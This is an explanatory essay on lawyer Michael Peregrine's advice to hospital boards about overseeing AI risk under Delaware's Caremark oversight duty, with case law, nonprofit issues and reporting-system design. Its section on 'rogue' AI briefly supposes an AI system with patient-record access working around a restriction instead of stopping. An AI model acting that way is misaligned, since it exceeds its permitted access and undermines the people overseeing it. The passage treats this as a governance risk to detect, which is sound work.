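# Michael W. Peregrine on Board Oversight of AI Risk and the Caremark Duty

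## Who Peregrine is and what the Caremark duty requires

Michael W. Peregrine is an American lawyer who advises boards of directors, chiefly those of nonprofit hospitals and health systems, on corporate governance. Since 2022 he has told them that overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) is the board's own responsibility, and that directors who neglect it could breach the Caremark duty. That duty, named after a 1996 Delaware court decision, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a board-level reporting system and to respond to what it shows. No court has yet ruled on a Caremark claim about AI, so he relies on cases about kickbacks, money laundering, and the safety of ice cream and aircraft.

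Peregrine earned his law degree at Northwestern University in 1980 and was for many years a partner in the Chicago office of the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, now McDermott Will & Schulte. In 2026 he became a Fellow at SullivanCotter, a consultancy, where he advises the corporate governance practice. SullivanCotter's profile, *Michael Peregrine*, lists board design, mergers and the oversight of legal, risk and compliance functions among his subjects. An older profile from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), also titled *Michael Peregrine*, lists colleges, disease charities, health insurers, drug companies and banks among his clients. He also coauthored three white papers on compliance that the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published jointly with the health lawyers' association.

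Peregrine is a senior contributor to Forbes, a regular presenter on the American Health Law Association's podcasts, the founder of McDermott Will & Emery's *Governing Health* podcast, and the author of the monograph *Conflicts of Interest and the Non-Profit Board*. McDermott's *Peregrine Publications* lists a client memo of his on board oversight of AI from April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. He discusses the subject most fully in three episodes of the association's podcast, two from December 2025 and one from April 2026. All of this is a practitioner's non-binding advice, and its legal force depends on what the Delaware judges have held.

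### The 1996 decision

Caremark International was a health care company that provided infusion therapy, growth hormone treatment and hemophilia care through some ninety branches. A substantial part of its revenue came from insurers, Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law prohibits providers from paying anyone for referring Medicare or Medicaid patients. Caremark paid physicians under consulting agreements and research grants, and some of those physicians prescribed its products. Federal grand juries issued indictments in 1994. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all.

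Shareholders had begun suing the directors in August 1994, the day after the first indictment and well before the guilty plea. They brought a derivative suit, which meant that they sued on the company's behalf for harm done to the company, and any money recovered would go to the company. The two sides settled for a set of promises about future supervision and asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to approve the terms. In *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor Allen (1996) had to judge how strong the shareholders' claims were, which required him to say what duty of supervision directors owe.

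Allen had to contend with *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), in which the Delaware Supreme Court had excused directors who did not know that their employees were violating antitrust law. The court had said that without cause for suspicion, directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage." Allen read the case narrowly, as allowing directors to presume their employees honest but not excusing a board from making sure that information about legal compliance could reach it. He reasoned that the state's takeover decisions had shown how seriously the courts took the board's role, and that a board cannot supervise without timely information. He also thought any rational director would take into account the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991, which raised the penalties for corporate crime and reduced them for companies with compliance programs.

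Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system the board considers adequate. He left the level of detail to the board's business judgment and accepted that no system would catch every violation. Directors could be liable only if their oversight had broken down in a "sustained or systematic" way. His example was a board's "utter failure" even to try to set up a reporting system. He conceded that this was a high bar, but thought it was probably good for shareholders because a lower one would discourage qualified people from serving.

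Caremark's directors easily met this standard. The company had a written guide to contracts with physicians, which lawyers usually reviewed every year. Its outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls, but a board committee had ordered a comprehensive compliance review even so. Experts had also advised the board that the contracts were lawful, though contestable. In the ruling that became the best-known statement of the duty, Allen called the claims "extremely weak," found no one at fault, and approved the settlement.

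### Two routes to liability, and why carelessness is not enough

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard ten years later, in Justice Holland's opinion in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against directors of the bank AmSouth. Two men had used custodial accounts at AmSouth to run a Ponzi scheme. The bank failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

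Holland set out two ways to establish oversight liability. A plaintiff can show that directors utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. Plaintiffs who argue the second usually point to red flags, which are warnings of serious risk or wrongdoing that reached the board and called for a response. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors *knew* they were not meeting their obligations.

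That knowledge requirement is the main limit on directors' liability. Delaware's judges treat bad faith as more culpable than negligence, even gross negligence. A director acts in bad faith by, for example, intentionally doing nothing despite a known duty to act, but not by trying to stay informed and doing it poorly.

The AmSouth case shows how much failure the standard tolerates. A federal regulator had concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight," but the shareholders' suit still failed. The board had approved written policies, a compliance department of nineteen professionals handled the subject, the responsible officer briefed directors every year, and a board committee oversaw the program quarterly. The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. Holland objected that they were trying to equate a bad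 outcome with bad faith.

Allen had analyzed oversight as part of the duty of care, the obligation to be attentive and informed. In *Stone*, Holland moved it to the duty of loyalty, which most people associate with self-dealing. He reasoned that a director cannot act loyally without a good-faith belief that her actions serve the corporation. A director who knowingly abandons her responsibilities has no such belief, so she is disloyal even if she gains nothing.

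This reclassification matters because a Delaware statute, section 102(b)(7), lets a company put a clause in its charter that excuses directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Companies adopt such clauses "almost universally," according to an article in the National Law Review, so a shareholder who proves only that directors were careless will usually collect nothing from them. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Directors therefore fear Caremark claims, even though they are very hard to win, because a shareholder who proves a breach can reach their personal assets.

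Courts decide most of these cases on the complaint alone. Because a derivative suit belongs to the company, a shareholder must normally ask the board to bring it, unless the directors could not consider the request impartially. Directors are not impartial if they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. So for the case to proceed, the shareholder must plead specific facts suggesting bad faith, usually without testimony from anyone who attended the board's meetings.

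### The Blue Bell case

For more than two decades few plaintiffs managed this. It began to look possible with a case about Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers. Early in 2015 listeria spread through its plants. Three people died, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts, and the company recalled every product, stopped production everywhere and laid off over a third of its workforce. The shutdown left Blue Bell so short of cash that it had to take a private equity investment, which diluted the existing shareholders, and one of them, Jack Marchand, sued.

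The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018. Blue Bell followed some food safety procedures, and regulators required it to monitor its plants. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* explains that the court therefore thought Marchand was questioning how well the reporting system worked, whereas a Caremark claim of this type has to show that none existed.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed after considering what information had reached the board. Hunton's *Board Oversight* reproduces the list of allegations in Marchand's complaint. No board committee dealt with food safety. Management had no regular process for telling the board about safety practices, risks or reports, and the board had no schedule for considering them. In the period before the deaths, management received reports containing what the court called "red, or at least yellow,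 flags" (Peregrine also uses "yellow flag" for a weaker warning). The minutes contained no evidence that anyone had passed these reports to the directors, although management did give them favorable news.

These gaps were worse than ordinary sloppiness because Blue Bell's only product was food. The court called food safety the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" facing the business (quoted in Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, 2019). If a board makes no effort to inform itself about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation," a court may infer that it did not make the good-faith effort Caremark requires (holding quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). Lawyers now call such an issue a mission-critical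 risk, meaning one so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it.

The directors' best argument was that Blue Bell worked in a heavily regulated industry and had complied with some of the rules. The justices replied that this "mundane reality" did not rule out an inference of bad faith, in a passage quoted in Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*. Managers learn about contamination from inspections and plant procedures, but these don't help a board that never hears the results.

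In *Marchand*, the justices decided only that the allegations, if true, supported an inference of bad faith, and they let the suit continue. They did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith or require a committee for every serious risk, and AmSouth's directors would have passed the same test. The suit did not reach trial until February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said in early April that it was the first Caremark claim to be tried and that a win for the directors was still highly probable.

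That long wait left several questions open. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) cites Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, as saying that a judgment could clarify what evidence proves bad faith, how closely an oversight failure must connect to the harm, and what "mission critical" covers. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, surveyed the Delaware cases and found no clear test for what is "mission critical". It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to business risks when the company has broken no law. Allen wrote of information about both legal compliance and business performance, but the suit before him was about crime.

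### Boeing, and the extension to officers

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the reasoning of *Marchand* to Boeing, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed hundreds of people. Patrick Meson, corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, summarizes the facts: no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board received no regular safety reports, and it failed to act after the first crash, in 2018, which was an obvious warning. These facts were a problem under both parts of the Caremark duty, to set up a reporting system and to respond to warning signs. The case matters for Peregrine's purposes because Boeing is a far larger and more complicated business than Blue Bell, and its size did not excuse the board from monitoring the risk most likely to kill its customers. The board later created a safety committee, and in August 2026 the same court dismissed a suit over a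 midair door-plug blowout, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported.

Two years after the first Boeing ruling, the Court of Chancery held in a McDonald's case that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight too. The claim concerned sexual harassment and an ousted executive. An officer's duty is narrower than a director's because it depends on the officer's area of responsibility. Meson's examples are a general counsel who approves a vendor's contract without supervising the vendor's work, and a chief compliance officer who certifies that a monitoring program exists without checking that it works. Officers, like directors, breach the duty only if they act in bad faith. The court eventually dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because the board had tried to repair the company's workplace culture.

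Peregrine wrote to clients about the McDonald's decision at once, in February 2023, and followed with two memos on its practical applications, in March and May. His interest is understandable because general counsel and compliance officers bring him in to advise boards, and the decision gave them a personal stake in whether information reaches the directors.

### What this means for a nonprofit hospital

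Unlike Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's, most of Peregrine's audience has no shareholders, so the Caremark doctrine fits his advice less closely.

The law of the state where an organization is incorporated generally governs its directors' duties. A hospital incorporated in Ohio is subject to Ohio's nonprofit statute, and Ohio's courts may find a Delaware opinion persuasive but need not follow it. Thomson Reuters's copy of Allen's opinion carries a warning that a federal court in northern Illinois declined to follow it in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation brought that suit on behalf of a bank, so it is weak evidence about hospitals, though Peregrine built his practice in Illinois.

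A nonprofit also has no shareholders to bring the usual derivative suit. The most likely plaintiff is the state attorney general, who in most states supervises charitable organizations on the public's behalf and can sue their directors. Peregrine wrote a memo for health care leaders about these officials in April 2023. Some states also let members of the organization or fellow directors sue, and if a hospital goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy trustee may take over the claim. Patients and donors usually have no standing. An attorney general who sues under a state's own charity laws does not have to meet the pleading rule for shareholders that decided *Stone*, and may seek something other than damages, such as new directors or closer supervision. Protection from personal liability also differs, because state statutes often shield unpaid nonprofit directors from negligence claims, on terms that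 vary by state.

Advisers still use Caremark as the standard, with decent reasons. American corporate law recognizes duties of care and loyalty outside Delaware too, so the Delaware opinions interpret obligations that a hospital director already has in some form. Disputes over nonprofit oversight produce few published rulings, whereas Delaware's judges have issued many oversight opinions, with enough detail about committees, reports and minutes for a board to compare its own practices. The ban on paying for referrals that was at issue in the original case also applies to hospitals.

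A more practical reason is proof. In *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a memorandum from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, Lipton, Cain and colleagues observe that courts still set a very high bar for oversight claims, and that the claims that survive have often involved companies with no records of active board supervision. A hospital board that can document regular reports and its responses would have good evidence of good faith before an attorney general or a judge in any state. Whether a board without such records has broken the law depends on the state, and in many states no court has decided the question.

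## Does AI risk fall under the Caremark duty?

In *Health Care Corporate Governance*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the American Health Law Association, Peregrine said governance lawyers had "long assumed" that directors' liability for AI would reflect the Caremark doctrine in some way. That assumption is sound for some uses of AI and weak for others. Since 2022 he has also applied his argument to more and more risks, and some of the later ones have little to do with what Delaware courts enforce.

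### How the claim widened

Peregrine (2022) began with a client memo in April 2022, prompted by a Wall Street Journal series on AI. He told boards that health systems were quickly adopting predictive models to advise clinicians. He mentioned Caremark only once, warning that AI failure "could rise to the level of" a mission-critical risk. Most of the memo was about preparing the compliance program for regulation he expected soon. Five days later, he argued in a Forbes article, *The Looming Board Challenge* (2022), that the conflict between AI's benefits and its dangers would probably reach companies before it reached regulators, and that the board was the best place to resolve it.

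In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Peregrine wrote about the testimony in Forbes, and again with the consultant David Jarrard in *The healthcare board's AI game plan*, published in Becker's Hospital Review. He and Jarrard acknowledged that AI might be a passing storm like cryptocurrency, but thought the stakes called for the board's direct attention.

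Peregrine made his fullest written argument in July 2023 in *The Argument for Strong Board Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog and written with Alya Sulaiman, then a fellow partner at McDermott. They conceded that no statute or court decision required boards to adopt particular procedures for AI, and that boards could not formally oversee every technology a company uses without creating an "unsupportable" bureaucracy. But they argued that AI was different because it combined unusual promise, complexity and risk, and that the risk mattered most.

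In March 2026, Peregrine identified two larger risks in *Potential Enterprise Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2026): AI could quickly become an autonomous and unpredictable "rogue" technology, and mass displacement of workers could disrupt the economy and society. In the podcast a month later, he added the reliability of the AI tools a hospital already uses and the question of when a company should speak publicly about AI.

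His vocabulary had changed too. Mission-critical risk is a legal category, while enterprise risk means any risk to the organization as a whole, such as a pandemic, a recession or a failed merger. Directors would be foolish to ignore an enterprise risk, but calling something an enterprise risk does not bring it under Caremark.

### Testing the premises

Together, these writings argue that AI is becoming central to what a hospital does, that its failures can seriously hurt people, and that no comprehensive federal regime supervises it in the board's place. They conclude that the board must have a system for learning about AI risk and must respond to the red flags the system reveals.

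Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88 percent of companies had used AI in at least one function, up from 50 percent five years earlier. But a company can use AI in one function without depending on it. Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University School of Law, offers better evidence of dependence in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that banks rely on machine learning to detect money laundering and that health care companies use algorithms to monitor their own compliance. At such companies, a software failure can cause the company to break the law. So the premise holds for particular uses, and a board has to find out which of these its organization has.

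The premise about harm is stronger. Peregrine and Sulaiman listed biased hiring algorithms, a mental health chatbot that gave patients rogue advice, an algorithm behind routine denials of care in Medicare Advantage (the privately run version of Medicare), and diagnoses so wrong that doctors had to override them. Jessica Lewis, a securities litigator at WilmerHale, adds in the firm's July 2026 podcast, *AI In the Public Interest*, that AI repeats its mistakes. A faulty model can do more damage than one careless employee because it makes the same error everywhere the company uses it.

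Peregrine and Sulaiman also thought it would be irresponsible to ignore a technology that some people consider an existential threat. This adds little to the argument that hospital boards have a duty to oversee AI, because they can do almost nothing about extinction. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard argued in late 2023, as Board Agenda reported, that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic AI risk, even at the companies that build the technology, and that governments must do so. His example was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Altman and took him back a week later under pressure from investors. The board of a hospital that only buys AI has far less influence over the technology than OpenAI's board had.

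In the April podcast, Peregrine said that there was no overarching federal structure for AI and that he saw no plan for one from the Trump administration. He added that existing federal rules and a patchwork of state laws probably reach any company's use of AI in some way. The regulatory gap gives boards a good practical reason to pay attention, because no agency is checking everything on their behalf. But it weakens his legal argument. Existing laws bring AI within the Caremark duty, and plaintiffs do best when they can point to a law the company broke, as with the kickback rules in the original case. Gaps in regulation leave them with fewer such laws.

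Lawyers at Akin Gump say the gap also leaves directors without a baseline for overseeing AI. Audit committees have detailed rules, and directors who follow them can be fairly sure that no court will find an "utter failure." The lawyers conclude that Caremark requires boards to take an enterprise-level view of AI risk. That is sensible advice, but Allen left the design of the reporting system to the board's judgment, and no Delaware court has required a separate system for AI.

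Matera thinks the Caremark duty covers AI that is central to compliance or safety, and that the legal standard has not changed. Directors do not have to understand how a model works, and they have not consciously disregarded a danger that their monitoring software failed to detect. But if someone warns the board that the software is missing things and the board does nothing, a court may have grounds to infer bad faith. Matera's examples of such warnings include a falling rate of alerts and a regulator's inquiry into a problem the software never reported.

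### Legal risk and business risk

The main objection to Peregrine's argument is that judges have mostly used Caremark to enforce compliance with the law and have resisted using it to punish bad business decisions.

The leading case is *Citigroup* (2009), in which shareholders sued the bank's directors over its enormous losses on subprime mortgages, arguing that they had ignored signs of trouble. Most of the supposed red flags were public reports that the mortgage market was getting worse. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. He distinguished directors who fail to stop fraud or crime from directors who misjudge how much risk the company should take, since taking risks is what businesses are for. If courts held directors liable for misjudging risk, he reasoned, judges would be second-guessing business decisions in hindsight.

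The 2022 *SolarWinds* decision involved a risk closer to AI. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates and used it to break into its customers' systems. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case even though, as the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics notes, the court acknowledged that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide online services. The shareholders had not alleged that SolarWinds broke any law, the direct harm came from outside criminals, and the board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, even if they did the job poorly. Glasscock did not rule out liability for a business risk in some extreme case.

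In August 2026 Justice Morgan Zurn applied similar reasoning when she dismissed the second Boeing suit, over the door-plug blowout. The plaintiffs had criticized the board for keeping its production targets. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), she said that they had not alleged the targets were illegal, and that the directors' knowledge of general safety risks did not establish bad faith. The same reasoning would protect a hospital board that approves an ambitious AI program knowing that AI sometimes makes mistakes. It would protect the board much less if the directors had learned that a particular tool was injuring patients and had done nothing.

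### A chatbot and a clinical tool

Two examples show where the line probably falls. Lewis's example of a peripheral use is an internal chatbot that helps employees find human resources documents. If it gives a nurse the wrong form, the hospital corrects the error. Management should check the tool, but a board that had never heard of it would not risk liability under Caremark. An AI system that screened job applicants would be more serious because discrimination law applies to hiring. Even so, hiring software is not as central to a hospital as food safety was to Blue Bell.

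Now suppose the hospital uses a model to warn staff which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lewis suggests that a Delaware court could readily find an AI risk mission-critical if the company is in a regulated industry and the tool is customer-facing and affects a core product. The sepsis model meets that description because treating patients is the hospital's core business, regulators supervise it closely, and a missed warning could kill someone.

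The model matters here, though, because it affects patient safety, which is the mission-critical risk. A hospital board that already receives regular safety reports may only need to make sure they cover AI. To bring a strong claim, a plaintiff would have to show that the board made no effort to learn whether the hospital's clinical tools were safe, or that it knew of serious failures and consciously ignored them. Software that prepares Medicare bills may be an equally strong example, since false claims to Medicare are illegal and the original Caremark case also concerned federal health care money.

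### What the courts have decided so far

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by May 14, 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lewis repeated the point in July. The Boeing decision came later, but it was about aircraft.

Two Delaware rulings have come close to the question. In 2024 a vice chancellor dismissed a shareholder's suit alleging that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralizing customer data to train AI. Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024) explains that the shareholder had not shown why he could sue without first asking the board to do so, so the ruling offers little guidance on AI oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a fraud case in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled on a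 company's false statements to investors about its AI.

Lewis looks instead to two recent oversight claims that survived motions to dismiss. Neither was about AI, and she does not name the cases. One involved a drug company's compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It is almost certainly the Teligent case of September 2025, which she and two colleagues wrote about that month. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes the allegation that former directors and officers failed to maintain systems for overseeing FDA compliance, a risk central to the company's operations.

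After Teligent went bankrupt, the administrator of its bankruptcy plan brought the claims directly for the company, so he did not have to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile. Many shareholder suits fail on that requirement. This makes the case unusually relevant to Peregrine's audience, because a bankrupt hospital's claims against its directors can similarly pass to a trustee.

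The other case involved a bank, probably Regions Financial. Lewis describes a claim that the order in which the bank processed deposits led to overdraft fees, which the court considered central to a bank's business. This may be the better analogy for AI because a faulty model, like a routine processing rule applied to many accounts, can do widespread harm without any employee intending it.

Caremark claims remain difficult despite these rulings. Debevoise reports that since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against the directors of several companies and let others proceed. After the Boeing decision, Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) advised that a shareholder still has to plead "fairly extreme facts." The first successful AI claim will probably look much like Teligent, with a regulated product, a known legal obligation and directors who made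 no real attempt to check.

### Layoffs caused by AI

Peregrine's argument about layoffs has a different basis. *Board Oversight Of AI-Driven Workforce Displacement*, written while he was still at McDermott, states that boards have no express legal duty to consider how AI-driven layoffs affect workers. Some laws apply to the layoffs. The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give notice of mass layoffs, and securities rules can require disclosure of the cost. A board must see that the company obeys such laws, but they do not require the board to weigh the human consequences.

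He derives that responsibility from the board's oversight of "human capital," meaning the workforce and its culture, which he regards as a corporate asset. The National Association of Corporate Directors encourages boards to ensure that technology augments human abilities rather than simply replacing them. He also relies on *Corporate Balance in the Face of Accelerating Technological Change*, a memo by Lipton, Schwartz and Adlerstein that urged boards to consider employees and communities instead of "myopically seeking immediate expense-line efficiencies at any cost." His moral authorities include Pope Leo XIV and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware.

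None of these sources creates a legal duty. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Strine argues that external regulation is essential because competition and investors push companies to shift the costs of new technology onto society. He would also turn the board's compensation committee into a workforce committee that gives employees more of a voice.

Peregrine's practical advice is similar and has become more specific. In *The Human Capital Committee Is Where the Action Is for Boards* (2026), he proposed that a board committee monitor material AI-related displacement, or consult with management about it, before it goes ahead. The committee would also work on retraining and on keeping senior employees whose judgment can make up for gaps in the AI. It would review what the company says about layoffs, since harsh or dehumanizing comments can badly damage morale. In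 the podcast, he suggested that the board decide in advance which decisions need its approval and which it only needs to hear about. He doubted that many boards were following Lipton's advice.

By April 2026 Peregrine was calling this oversight a "fundamental obligation," which is stronger than his own legal analysis supports. Delaware's courts have allowed an oversight claim about the treatment of employees. Akin Gump's February 2026 summary describes how McCormick let a suit proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings who had allegedly failed to respond to clear red flags of sexual misconduct. But sexual misconduct at work can violate the law and the company's own rules, while a lawful layoff is ordinarily a business decision, even if it is cruel or shortsighted. The Caremark duty might apply if a hospital replaced so many nurses with software that patients were in danger,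 but the claim would then be about the patients. For a nonprofit, the better argument may be its charitable mission, which gives directors a reason separate from Caremark to consider the community.

### Alarming forecasts and "rogue" AI

Much of Peregrine's concern in 2026 came from predictions by people in the technology industry. He cited a January essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI would "test who we are as a species" (Kahn, 2026). He also mentioned forecasts of huge white-collar job losses.

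Peregrine wants directors to treat the forecasts as serious projections by serious people, even if they don't believe them, and to "kick the tires" by asking experts whether the danger is realistic and what it would mean for the hospital, its workers and the community. If the board cannot confirm the risk, it should "exhale" and return to its normal agenda. If the risk looks like a yellow or red flag, the board should respond, perhaps by expanding employee training or holding executives more accountable for the results of AI projects.

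This is good advice for handling uncertain information, and following it takes little effort. But Peregrine presents it as part of the Caremark analysis, where it fits poorly. An essay about the future of humanity is even more general than the reports of a falling mortgage market that did not persuade Chandler in *Citigroup*. A board that ignored Amodei altogether might be unwise, but that alone would not be evidence of bad faith.

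"Rogue" AI means systems that act on their own outside their instructions. In *Rogue AI is already here*, a March commentary in Fortune, Krueger (2026) treated it as a present problem. Peregrine called the concern "unsettling but legitimate" in the podcast and asked whether individual organizations can identify and deal with such behavior on their own.

For a hospital, the main difficulty could be detecting AI failures. Suppose an AI system with access to patient records worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If nobody detected this, the directors could not have consciously ignored it, although a plaintiff might ask whether they had made any effort to learn about such failures. News of an incident at a supplier is at most a yellow flag, a reason to ask whether the hospital gives similar systems access to patient records or outside websites. If a system misused that access at the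 hospital itself and the directors heard about it, that would be an ordinary red flag.

### When a company should speak publicly

Peregrine thinks some of these problems are too large for one organization, and that the federal government is unlikely to address them soon. He therefore wants boards to be ready to use what he calls the "corporate social voice," a company's public position on a social issue. He held this idea before he became concerned with rogue AI behavior or layoffs. His list of posts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog shows that in 2023 he recommended that companies speak out about weak public health preparedness and about a dispute over speech at Stanford Law School.

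Peregrine is more cautious on AI. He recommends that the board have a process for deciding whether to speak, though he says the board may never need to use it. He says directors should ask whether the issue affects the organization's business or mission and whether a statement would make any difference. They should also consider the possible backlash, because many consumers dislike corporate statements on social issues and officials in Washington may resent criticism. He would first try quieter measures, such as discussing the issue with other hospitals within the limits of antitrust law or asking a trade association to raise it with legislators.

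The Caremark duty does not require a company to take a public position, so a board that chooses silence after considering these questions is exercising ordinary business judgment. Charitable hospitals have another reason to be careful, because federal tax law limits how much they may lobby and forbids them to support candidates for office.

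## Reporting systems and the roles of management, counsel and compliance

Peregrine usually clears up a confusion about the term "AI governance" before he describes how AI risks should reach a board. Many organizations use the term for the internal policies, standards and teams with which executives control AI. He and Sulaiman complained about this usage in their 2023 CLS Blue Sky Blog article, and he has repeated the point since. He considers this management work essential but says it cannot replace board oversight. In the second of his December 2025 podcasts for the American Health Law Association (AHLA), he said he still gets asked why the board should do anything when the organization already has AI governance. He answers that directors can rely on much of what the management team produces but must also be able to examine that team's work.

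### Who decides what

In Peregrine's scheme, management develops the AI strategy and brings it to the board, then buys or builds the tools, deploys them, runs the controls, and hires and fires. The board oversees how executives carry out the strategy, monitors where the organization uses AI, makes sure compliance and risk controls exist, sets basic policy, and approves certain decisions. He calls the board's tasks "narrow and focused" and thinks they are the same duties directors have toward any other part of the business, applied to a "pretty funky kind of operation."

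Peregrine wants a written decision tree showing which AI deals, ventures, innovation projects and investments need board approval, because these involve a lot of money. A hospital board might then vote on a partnership with an AI company but not on new scheduling software. He expects more friction when directors look into conflicts of interest, pay and corporate values within the AI function, as they might if a researcher owned shares in a startup whose product the hospital was testing.

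The boundary between governance and management will never be exact. Peregrine (2017) warned against assuming that it is clear in *The Difference Between Governance and Management*, years before he wrote about AI. The problem is worse with AI because many of the managers who run it have never worked with a board. He recommends that directors and the AI team each explain what they think their job is and work out where those jobs overlap, with a facilitator if necessary.

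He and Jarrard also proposed a management-level AI ethics panel in their 2023 article for Becker's Hospital Review. It would make sure that the organization applied proper "guardrails" to its own use of AI. The panel could stop an unsuitable project early, but the board would still need its own way to learn about the projects the panel approved.

### Building the reporting system

Peregrine starts with the compliance program that a hospital already has. In the April 2026 AHLA episode, he suggested that the compliance officer find out whether the program picks up AI risks and, if a separate system does that, how the two connect and how quickly the information gets to the board. He and his colleague Jennifer Geetter had given similar advice in a webinar, which McDermott summarized in *AI and the Next Frontier* (2023). They said that companies need not start from scratch, because many AI problems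 overlap with privacy, FDA rules, marketing and contracts. This makes practical sense, because a nurse who sees a dangerous recommendation on a screen should not have to decide whether it is an AI problem or a patient safety problem before reporting it.

But a compliance program mostly checks whether people have followed rules, and an AI tool can satisfy every rule and still give wrong answers. So Peregrine also wants management to brief the board more often on the reliability of the tools already in use, separately from ordinary compliance reports. He mentions dashboards but not what they should measure. For a diagnostic tool, the obvious measures are missed cases, false alarms, and how often doctors override it.

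Directors can interpret such numbers only if they know roughly what is acceptable. Peregrine and Sulaiman proposed that the board and management agree on a risk profile, meaning the level of risk the organization will accept for its possible uses of AI. They suggested using former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld's framework, which separates what people know, what they know they don't know, and what they don't realize they don't know. A gradual loss of accuracy belongs in the last group unless someone measures it.

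The system also needs a rule for when a warning goes to the board. Peregrine's decision tree covers deals, and the authority matrix he proposed in April covers layoffs, but neither covers a tool that has started to fail. In that case, he says managers should immediately take the warning to whichever committee monitors AI and tell the directors what it means.

Peregrine insists on the explanation because AI risk is less familiar to lay directors. He thinks most hospital boards recognize the red flags of regulatory trouble fairly easily, but doubts they would recognize those of AI as easily. One likely reason is that a subpoena or a critical inspection report comes from an authority and identifies the problem, and directors have seen other hospitals pay penalties. A change in a model's error rate means little to directors until someone explains how many patients it affects. In an earlier article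 about misconduct, *Recognizing the Contours of a Warning Sign*, Peregrine advised general counsel to describe red flags to directors in practical terms instead of trying to list them all. That approach suits AI well because nobody could write a complete list of its red flags.

Immediate escalation can overload directors. In an autumn 2025 AHLA episode, Peregrine said that directors were already receiving more information than they could absorb, and he recommended one-page memos. If managers sent the board every anomaly, directors could easily overlook an important one. General counsel at a forum described in NACD's *GC Forum* favored "measured communication, and disciplined escalation." A hospital could escalate urgent problems quickly without overloading directors by setting thresholds in advance, so that possible harm to patients goes to the committee the same day and minor errors wait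 for the quarterly report. Peregrine leaves those thresholds to each organization, although setting them may be the hardest part.

Finally, the board has to respond. Directors can question management, bring in an expert, restrict the tool or decide that the evidence does not yet call for action. Waiting can be reasonable if they have considered the warning and set a date to revisit it.

### An illustration: a diagnostic tool loses accuracy

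In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI tool that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. In tests before the purchase, the tool caught 92 of every 100 cancers. The hospital then replaces its X-ray machines, and the new images differ slightly from the ones the developer used to train the tool. Six months later, the tool catches only 80 of every 100 cancers. The software still runs normally, so it shows no error message.

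Several radiologists notice cancers that the tool missed and report them through the patient safety system. Management's AI team tests the tool on recent images and confirms that its performance has declined. The general counsel and the chief compliance officer decide whether the hospital must notify a regulator, the manufacturer or patients. The executive in charge tells the board committee the same day.

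She should tell the directors that the tool now misses 20 cancers in every 100 instead of 8, that radiologists are rereading every scan taken since the machines changed, and that management wants to switch the tool off until the manufacturer fixes it. Reporting that the tool's sensitivity had fallen by twelve percentage points would be accurate but would mean little to a director who had spent his career in real estate. The directors approve switching the tool off, ask whether other tools use images from the same machines, and set a date for the next report.

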